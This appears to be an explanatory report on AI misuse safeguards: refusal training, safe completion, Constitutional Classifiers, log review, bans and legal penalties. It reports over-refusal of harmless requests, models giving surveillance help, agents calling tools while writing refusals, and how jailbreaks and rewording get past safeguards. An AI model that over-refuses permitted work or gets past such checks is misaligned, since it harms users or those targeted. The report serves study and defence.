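# Refusing harmful requests to AI systems and penalising misuse, and where both fail

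## How refusal and punishment are meant to work together

Companies that run AI systems for the public, called providers, try to prevent harmful use in two ways. They build the system to decline dangerous requests, and when someone misuses it anyway, the provider or the state imposes a consequence, which may be a closed account, a report to the police, a lawsuit or a prison sentence. The systems are mostly general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, along with image generators and models that anyone can download. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use.

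The law combined prevention and punishment long before AI. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal controls by when they act: before the deed, after the deed whether or not it causes harm, or only after harm. Shavell's example of the first is a fence around a reservoir. Polluters are hard to catch and a fence is cheap, so it makes sense to keep everyone out. Nobody would put a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving, so the law lets people drive and fines them for speeding. A chatbot's refusal acts before the deed, like the fence. An account ban punishes an attempt whether or not it causes harm, and courts award damages only after harm.

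### From a request to a sanction

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a program that will lock a dentist's patient records until the dentist pays him. The first obstacle is the model, which the provider has trained not to answer such requests, using ratings from people or other AI systems. Declining all or part of a request is called a refusal. The model has only the text of the conversation to go on, and a refusal has no consequence for the man except that he has to ask again. He may also find a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should have stopped. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence and as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

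Providers therefore add a classifier, a separate automated system that scores a request or an answer for harm and can block it. The Gemini paper describes such systems as standard for the most capable models. These classifiers also work from the text. Reading all of it takes computing power and delays the answer, so the paper turns to detectors that read the model's internal signals and need less computing power.

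Some misuse looks harmless one message at a time. A request for code that encrypts files is ordinary unless the same account has also asked for help with a ransom note. Connecting the two requires a later review of the logs. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag an account or conversation and trained staff who then read the flagged material in context. Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of its most capable models for 30 days because espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). By default, no Anthropic employee can read those conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

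How much the provider can see depends on how the man reached the model. Many businesses go through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the traffic it needs for abuse detection and does not share it with the company that made the model. AWS can question the customer and suspend access. Some business customers have also objected to anyone else holding their data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt models that came with 30-day storage. In response, Anthropic planned a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud, and let eligible customers go without retention in the meantime. According to Anthropic's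 *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers still cover those customers, but without stored conversations, a later review has much less to examine.

If the reviewers find the ransom program, the provider can act at once, without going to court or knowing who the man is. OpenAI disables the account, may ban his other accounts, and takes steps to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. For lesser violations, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings and limits on sharing content.

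Any heavier penalty requires knowing who the user is. The provider may hold an email address and payment details, but these may not identify the right person. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic would ask for government-issued identity documents, but only for some uses. Persona, a contractor, holds the documents and selfies Anthropic collects this way. If the man used a product that another firm had built on the model, the provider may know only the firm. The firm's software reaches the model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer and not the person typing. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that such firms give each user an ID, lets them choose whether to share the IDs with Anthropic, and asks them to scramble any they share. The dentist's lawyers could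 also struggle to link a person to an account, since OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* warns that a name, an internet address or a phone number may not be enough to find one.

Police can become involved in two ways. The provider may report a user on its own initiative, known as a referral, which OpenAI says it does when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Police may also already have a suspect and ask the provider for data. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order or warrant from American authorities to release account details, and a warrant or its equivalent to release what the user wrote. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Foreign police may have to request data under a legal assistance treaty between governments.

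Government requests for user data are few but growing. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for account details and handed over data in 146 of them. It also received 75 requests for content and handed over data in 62. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. In the same six months, Anthropic received 22 government requests for user data, covering 63 accounts. The great majority of these bans therefore can't have led to a police request to Anthropic. Many of them will have had nothing to do with crime, since the company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, and a police request need not concern a banned user at all.

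A court sees what police, prosecutors or a suing party bring to it, and can imprison, fine, award damages or order someone to stop. A regulator usually deals with the provider and may never look at an individual user. For instance, Newsday reported that the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction some weeks later.

### The arithmetic of layers

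A classifier can block harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, but how much it helps depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the classifier fails to block 10%. If these failures are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful requests get past both. If the classifier misses exactly the requests that the model misses, it adds nothing, and 10% get through.

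The protection a second layer adds depends on how often it fails on the requests the first has missed. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests overall, but the second misses 40% of those the first missed, then 4% of harmful requests pass both. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the hope behind defence-in-depth, which is that although every current technique has flaws, layers of them can protect much better than any one alone. How far that holds depends on how much the layers overlap, and the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that they overlap heavily.

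Even the good figure of 1% applies only to a single request, and a person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches one half at 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a request once will often refuse a slight variation of it. Repeated attempts still raise the chance of success, which is why the layers need the log review behind them. The attempts leave a trail, and a provider that notices it at the tenth attempt can close the account.

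### What a penalty weighs

The usual way to reckon the effect of punishment comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if it promises him more than he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Let *Y* be his gain from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment expressed in money, and *U* the value he places on an outcome. The offence is then worth

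*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

to him. A rise in either *p* or *f* makes it worth less. For someone indifferent to risk the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pf*, so that all he needs to know about the law is the expected penalty, the probability of punishment times its size. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, put it in one line: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters like $100.

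Misuse of an AI system is punished only if someone detects it, connects the account to a person, and imposes the sanction. Invented but not absurd probabilities for these steps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each counting only the cases that passed the previous step. The chance of punishment is then 0.01, so a $100,000 penalty has an expected cost of $1,000. A man who expects $5,000 from the dentist still comes out $4,000 ahead on average.

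Perfect monitoring by the provider would double the chance of detection to 1, but would raise the expected penalty only from $1,000 to $2,000. With monitoring unchanged, the expected penalty would rise to $10,000 if the authorities punished everyone they identified. The provider controls detection and has some influence on identification through what it asks of people who open accounts. Punishment depends on police, prosecutors and courts, often in another country. A ban requires only detection. The lost subscription and inconvenience may amount to only $200 for the man, but if half of misuse leads to a ban, the expected penalty is $100, a tenth of that from the threat of a $100,000 judgment.

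Research on ordinary crime only partly supports this. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that the chance of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment, partly because criminals know little about the sanctions. Becker's model allows for this, since offenders who like risk respond more to *p* than to *f*. But the institute also found no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to the effect, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that treats every step alike. If the finding carries over to AI misuse, which is uncertain, the $10,000 above is too optimistic and visible detection deters more than the formula implies.

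Repeated attempts make an offender more likely to get past the layers of safeguards, but they also make him more likely to be punished. Stigler noted that the chance of at least one conviction approaches certainty as offences add up. If each offence carries a 1% chance of conviction, an offender has about a 50% chance of at least one conviction by his 69th offence.

For some people the expected penalty is near zero, however large the penalty set by statute. One such group is people and firms who cannot pay what a court orders, which Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $5,000 can lose at most $5,000, so at a probability of 0.01 a $100,000 judgment amounts to an expected loss of only $50. A court can still imprison him if he lives where its orders are enforced. If he lives in a country that will not extradite him, the third figure in the chain drops to almost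 nothing.

State agencies pay their hackers and shelter them from arrest. In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Maurer and Hinck (2019) counted 24 American cases since 2013 against 93 foreign nationals, for hacking and online influence operations linked to states. Most of those charged had not been arrested. Maurer and Hinck concluded that the charges had not harmed the states behind the operations enough to make them stop. They thought freelancers might be more cautious, since a charged hacker risks arrest in any of the more than 100 countries that have an extradition treaty with the United States. Punishment is also unlikely to deter a person who means to die in an attack, because they have already accepted a greater loss than a court could impose.

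People whom no penalty would deter have to be stopped by measures that prevent the act itself, which is Shavell's argument for the fence. A ban is partly such a measure. Becker observed that prison, besides deterring crime, keeps inmates from committing offences outside. Closing an account likewise takes the tool away from a user, though only until he opens another.

### Honest users in the way

Many harmful requests look the same as harmless ones, so a provider that refuses more of them also turns away more legitimate users. A parent arranging the cupboard under the sink may ask a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and a person who wants to poison someone may type the same words. Such a request is called dual use because it serves both purposes, and nothing in it shows which one the user has in mind. The provider can protect the poisoner's intended victim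 only by also refusing the parent. Reviewing logs can sometimes distinguish the two users by their other requests, but only after the chatbot has answered.

A false positive is a harmless request or user that a safeguard wrongly blocks, flags or bans. For example, a filter may stop a counsellor from getting a summary of her notes on a patient in crisis because the notes mention suicide. AWS describes this problem among its public-sector customers, including police analysts whose work involves reading threats. Adding more layers of safeguards makes the problem worse, since two classifiers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently of each other, will together block almost 2%. Because misuse is rare, even a small error rate can mean that most alarms are false.

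Mistakes do more harm as the provider's response becomes more severe. A counsellor whose request is refused can rephrase it, but one who is banned loses the tool, and one whom the provider reports may have to explain herself to the police. Wrongful bans are hard to count. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them may have had good grounds. Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. As Stigler pointed out, convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives less protection from punishment.

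Nine cases from 2024 to 2026 concern different parts of the chain. OpenAI's safe-completion training deals with the refusal itself, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers deal with the screen around the model. The case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, involves a regulator, and another case covers outside tests of how well the layers of several systems hold. Four cases concern punishment: the companies' account bans, the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, Microsoft's lawsuit against people who sold stolen access to AI, and the penalties for AI-made sexual images. The last case is open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them without going through a provider.

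## Training a model to refuse: OpenAI's safe-completion method

A language model that has only been trained to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. If a user asks for ransomware, the model continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, which may mean writing the ransomware. Companies then train the model to refuse, in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The company pairs many requests with the answers it would like the model to give, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. Some of the pairs match a dangerous request with a polite refusal. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request. A separate model, called a reward model, scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose the model refuses the ransom request in three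 tries out of ten, and a refusal scores 1 while a program scores 0. After one update it might refuse in four tries out of ten, and after many updates in nearly all. The model has learned its probability of refusing from examples, so a request unlike them may still get an answer. Anyone who has the parameters can also train the model to stop refusing.

### Teaching the model the written policy

For years, models learned a company's written safety rules only indirectly, from answers that raters had labelled using those rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributed the resulting mistakes to models having to infer the rules from examples and respond at once, with no time to think about borderline cases.

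OpenAI introduced a training method called deliberative alignment to fix both problems in o1 and o3, its early reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI placed the relevant part of its policy in front of a request and had a model reason about the policy and respond. It then deleted the policy, leaving training examples that each contained a request, reasoning that refers to the policy, and an answer. A model has to recall the policy unaided to reproduce these examples. A grader with access to the policy filtered out bad examples and later scored answers during reinforcement learning, so people did not have to label either.

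In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks, in disguised form, how to pay for a website without the police tracing him. In its reasoning, o1 identifies the disguise, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and then refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 gave fewer harmful answers than its predecessor GPT-4o and refused harmless requests less often. The method still trained the model to choose between complying and refusing.

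### One request in two wordings

That choice works well for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use ones. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user might be preparing a fireworks display, solving a physics exercise or building a bomb.

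When the question was worded like an engineering problem, o3 classed it in its reasoning as a technical calculation and answered in full, even recommending components. Yuan and colleagues then reworded the question to open with a demand to be told how to light the charge at a distance. In its reasoning, o3 classed this version as instructions for using a weapon, and it refused in one sentence. Both versions were requests for the same information, but the model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, and a small change of wording changed that judgement.

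A company that trains a model this way has to either refuse honest users or help dangerous ones, as with the question about cleaning products. But many dual-use questions, for instance in virology, have both a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. Training on a yes-or-no decision doesn't teach the model to find the general answer.

### Scoring the answer

Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. It keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment, but the examples in the first stage now show three kinds of response. The model answers a harmless request in full. When the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational details. When it can't safely help even in part, it declines, explains briefly and suggests something else.

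The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One grader gives each answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the answer complies fully with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mark milder ones. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user wanted, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

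*r* = *h* · *s*

The invented scores below illustrate the difference using the fireworks question. The columns for refusal training assume its simplest version, in which an answer scores 1 if the model correctly complies or refuses and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Refusal training, if the request looks harmless | Refusal training, if it looks harmful | Safe completion, *h* · *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the specifications | 1 | 0 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
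| One-sentence refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 |
| No specifications, but sources and safe alternatives | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |

Under refusal training, the best answer depends on how the request looks, and when refusing is right, a useful refusal scores no higher than a bare one. Safe completion scores the third answer highest however the user phrases the question. GPT-5 gave this kind of answer. It declined to provide the specifications, referred the user to fireworks safety standards, a licensed technician and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with the numbers left blank. This answer would help an honest technician less than o3's did.

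Because the reward is the product of *h* and *s*, a zero on either score makes the reward zero. If the scores were added instead, a dangerous but perfectly helpful answer would earn 1, as much as a safe but useless one. But even with multiplication, a more detailed answer with *h* = 0.9 and a mild violation, *s* = 0.8, earns 0.72, more than the fully compliant answer's 0.6. So although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, the formula gives a higher reward for a mild violation whenever it adds enough helpfulness.

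OpenAI also had to rewrite the policy, since graders can't score an answer against rules about requests. The old rules on illegal activity required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. The new rules are based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give him even general information that it would give to anyone else.

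Other researchers have left the decision to refuse unchanged and improved how the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model towards explaining its refusal and offering constructive help.

### What the comparisons found

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI ran two comparisons. The controlled one used two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This is closer to what users encounter, but the two models differ in much besides safety training, so its effect is harder to isolate. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then graded each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness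 from 1 to 4.

GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts but left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. This supports the narrower claim that the method helps where intent is unclear, and much of GPT-5's gain on openly malicious requests probably came from other improvements. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model in that comparison did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations.

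Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point in the controlled comparison. Much of that rise may come from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3. A model that explains its refusals scores higher even if it provides nothing the user asked for.

Safe completion also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological weapons and other biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

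An automated grader that applies OpenAI's policy may favour a model that OpenAI trained with a similar grader. Yuan and colleagues therefore had people compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy, with three to five reviewers for each pair. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers as safe, against 85% of o3's.

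OpenAI's later system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show less consistent results. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes significant gains on illegal-activity prompts in the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 to safe completion. That version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Eleven months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared several generations on difficult prompts about violent illegal behaviour. GPT-5.1 gave acceptable answers to 95.5% of them, GPT-5.2 to 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its series, to 93.4%.

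OpenAI chose those prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so the results overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each. OpenAI forecast that about 9 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy and about 70 would violate its policy on sexual content. It ran both tests without the classifiers.

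### Plain requests that succeed

Some of the failures happen even when the request isn't disguised. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, wrote 110 requests for help with surveillance and related abuses, such as profiling individuals, monitoring activists and running disinformation campaigns. Half were direct requests in plain language, and the rest used disguises from earlier research on jailbreaks. Between March and May 2026, the researchers entered each request once on ChatGPT's public website, in a fresh session and without logging in. One person read and coded every answer.

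ChatGPT gave substantive help in 73 cases (66.4%). It did so for 33 of the 55 direct requests (60.0%) and 40 of the 55 disguised ones (72.7%). We can't infer much from this about how much a disguise adds, because the two sets covered different scenarios and a gap of seven answers could well be chance in sets this small. Hussain and Vincent also retried the 22 failed direct requests with a standard jailbreak text in front, and 8 succeeded, though some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

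ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as facial recognition with social scoring (11 of 12 cases), and least often with disinformation (8 of 18). A request for a system that recognises faces across 500 cameras reads like an engineering job, and it could come from an airport or a secret police force. Safe completion should produce a general answer here, but ChatGPT specified the hardware and software. It gave similar detail for a covert network of microphones in an apartment building, where an innocent purpose is much harder to imagine.

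The 66.4% does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance, because Hussain and Vincent developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT itself and kept disguises that had worked in a pilot. They could not tell which version of the model they were using. Their yes-or-no coding did not measure how dangerous an answer was, and it applied their standard rather than OpenAI's, so OpenAI may mean to allow some of the answers. They also did not check how much of the material a web search would have found. Their reliance on one human coder is less worrying, because two AI models that coded the same answers agreed with the human in 84.5% to 95.5% of cases. The study does establish that in 2026 a person could get detailed help with plainly abusive surveillance by asking ChatGPT for it.

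Three answers to disguised requests contained both a refusal and working code for a narrower but still harmful version of the task. An automated grader that researchers often use to measure jailbreaks flagged none of them. Safe completion encourages answers that decline one part of a request and help with another, so a refusal no longer shows that the whole answer is safe.

### Agents that act before they refuse

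A written refusal is also too late if the model has already acted. Many models now work as agents that use software tools to open web pages, send messages or make payments. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training on written answers carries over to the decision to use a tool. They gave seven small open-weight models 296 harmful tasks, each with the address of a real web page on the subject, and a tool that could fetch the page. Each model had to decide whether to fetch the page before seeing its contents.

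The share of harmful tasks for which a model fetched the page ranged from 7.8% for Mistral-7B to 89.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Once a model had fetched the page, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. In 33.6% of the harmful tasks where a model used the tool, it also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page does no damage in itself, but a model that behaved the same way with a payment tool would send the money even though it also wrote a refusal.

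Low tool use did not make a model safe either. Mistral-7B often answered from memory instead of reading the page, and 64.5% of those answers were harmful. Three closed models, whose parameters are not public, called the tool for 21% to 44% of harmful tasks and 93% to 99% of harmless ones, so they distinguished between the two, but far from reliably.

Adding safety warnings to the instructions or the tool's description cut harmful calls by 14.2 percentage points on average. Training models to refuse the same tasks in plain text also reduced the calls in some cases, but did not eliminate them. Developers therefore need to train and test the action itself. Because the seven models have at most 12 billion parameters, their exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores OpenAI's own agents on their actions as well as their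 final replies, and reports that GPT-6 Astra avoids harmful actions better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cost in refused questions

Over-refusal, the false positive of refusal training, happens when the model itself declines a harmless request. OpenAI measures it in biology with separate sets of severe, dual-use and harmless prompts. The September 2026 figures below are for the models without outer safeguards.

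| Model | Unsafe answers, severe prompts | Unsafe answers, dual-use prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three sets, so safety and helpfulness can improve together. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave far fewer dangerous answers but refused twice as many harmless questions. OpenAI reports that, over a broader range of subjects, the GPT-6 models handle harmful requests more safely and also refuse fewer harmless ones. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three models, got high scores on jailbreak tests, but OpenAI says some of them may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

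A small percentage can still affect many people. Suppose users ask 100,000 biology questions, of which 100 are severe and the rest harmless, and the rates in the table hold. GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 6 dangerous answers and refuse about 1,100 harmless questions. GPT-6 Astra would give almost no dangerous answers but refuse about 2,200 harmless questions. Astra would therefore refuse roughly 200 more harmless questions for each dangerous answer it prevented. That trade-off seems reasonable if the answer would have helped someone start an epidemic, but absurd if they could have found it in a textbook. The actual ratio depends on how rare dangerous questions are, which nobody outside the companies knows.

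The biosecurity group SecureBio found the same trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

Treating users differently can ease the trade-off. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's training lets OpenAI make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Research organisations can apply for access to riskier biological answers, and OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use before granting access.

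## Classifiers that screen every exchange: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen exchanges with some of its Claude models and catch what refusal training misses. It can retrain the classifiers without changing the model. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because a written list of rules, the constitution, determines what they block.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject rather than just one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why Anthropic worries about these most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions, and a jailbreak that worked on only one question would get them past only one step. They would also have trouble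 telling a correct answer from a wrong one.

### Written rules and invented conversations

The constitution lists what to allow as well as what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, prohibit help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals and permit explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry. Without the permitted subjects, the classifiers would block far too many harmless requests.

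Anthropic had a language model write most of the training examples. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote requests on all the listed subjects, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers removed any refusals. They made more examples by translating and rephrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless questions. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule in plain English and generate new examples from it.

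In the 2025 design, Anthropic used these examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier read the request, and the output classifier read only the answer, while Claude was still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a set threshold.

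The output classifier has to stop a harmful answer early, because the user has already seen everything before that point. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 jailbreak attempts and found 117 in which something harmful had appeared before the classifier stopped the answer. They also had to choose the threshold at which it stops one. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so a classifier's success rate means little without its refusal rate on harmless requests.

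### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, or authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to measure and repair it. It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. The best participant, across all their attempts, got six of the ten questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it.

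Sharma and colleagues then reran a sample of the participants' prompts to see how much each layer contributed. A version of Claude without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training is probably more effective in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because the participants had written the prompts to get around it.

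To make the system practical to use, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons, but when the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

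In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break a version of its classifiers focused on chemical weapons. The test had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people passed at least one level, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

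Outside participants found a universal jailbreak in less than a week, although the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept setting them off.

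Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much protection remains when an attacker gets some of the answers. They imagined a weapons project with many steps, all of which must succeed. With full help from an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step with a probability of 0.95. With the classifiers in place he gets full help on 60% of the steps and partial help on the rest, where his chance is only 0.5. His average chance per step is then

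0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, his chance of finishing falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%. Over five steps it falls only from 77% to 27%, so the large benefit depends on a long chain of steps. The model also assumes that he can't ask again after a step fails, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) makes a related objection to Anthropic's view that sustained help is the greater danger. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two points, so a single answer could make a large difference, and a jailbreak that is far from universal might be enough.

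### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 classifiers screened requests and answers separately, so they could miss an exchange that was harmful only when read as a whole. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this and then made the resulting system efficient enough to run on all traffic.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checked the request alone, then rechecked the conversation, including the request, after each batch of tokens Claude wrote. It used a larger model to check the answers than the older pair had, so it needed 50% more computing power.

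To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid red-teamers, this time to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote a checklist for each question from an unguarded model's answers, then was run again to count how many of the items appeared in each answer the red-teamers obtained. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. Anthropic defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

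Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers said they took an average of 27 hours to find each one. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight questions, and it took its discoverer 100 hours to find.

Attacks that got past the older classifiers could also make Claude less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker would therefore have received worse advice, but the difference between the two results suggested that someone might find an attack that reduced accuracy less than either.

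### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger one. Only the larger classifier can cause a refusal, so the small one can flag exchanges far more readily than the final system refuses them. It passed on about 10% of traffic.

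The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, running the large one on 100 exchanges uses 300 units. The cascade uses 130 units, with 100 for the first check and 30 for the large classifier to check the ten exchanges passed on to it. The cascade and a more efficient large classifier together cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

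An attack on a cascade succeeds if it fools either classifier, whereas an attack on independent layers has to get past all of them. This is because the large classifier checks only the exchanges that the small one flags. If the small classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the large one blocks 95% of those, the cascade stops about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks its testers had written.

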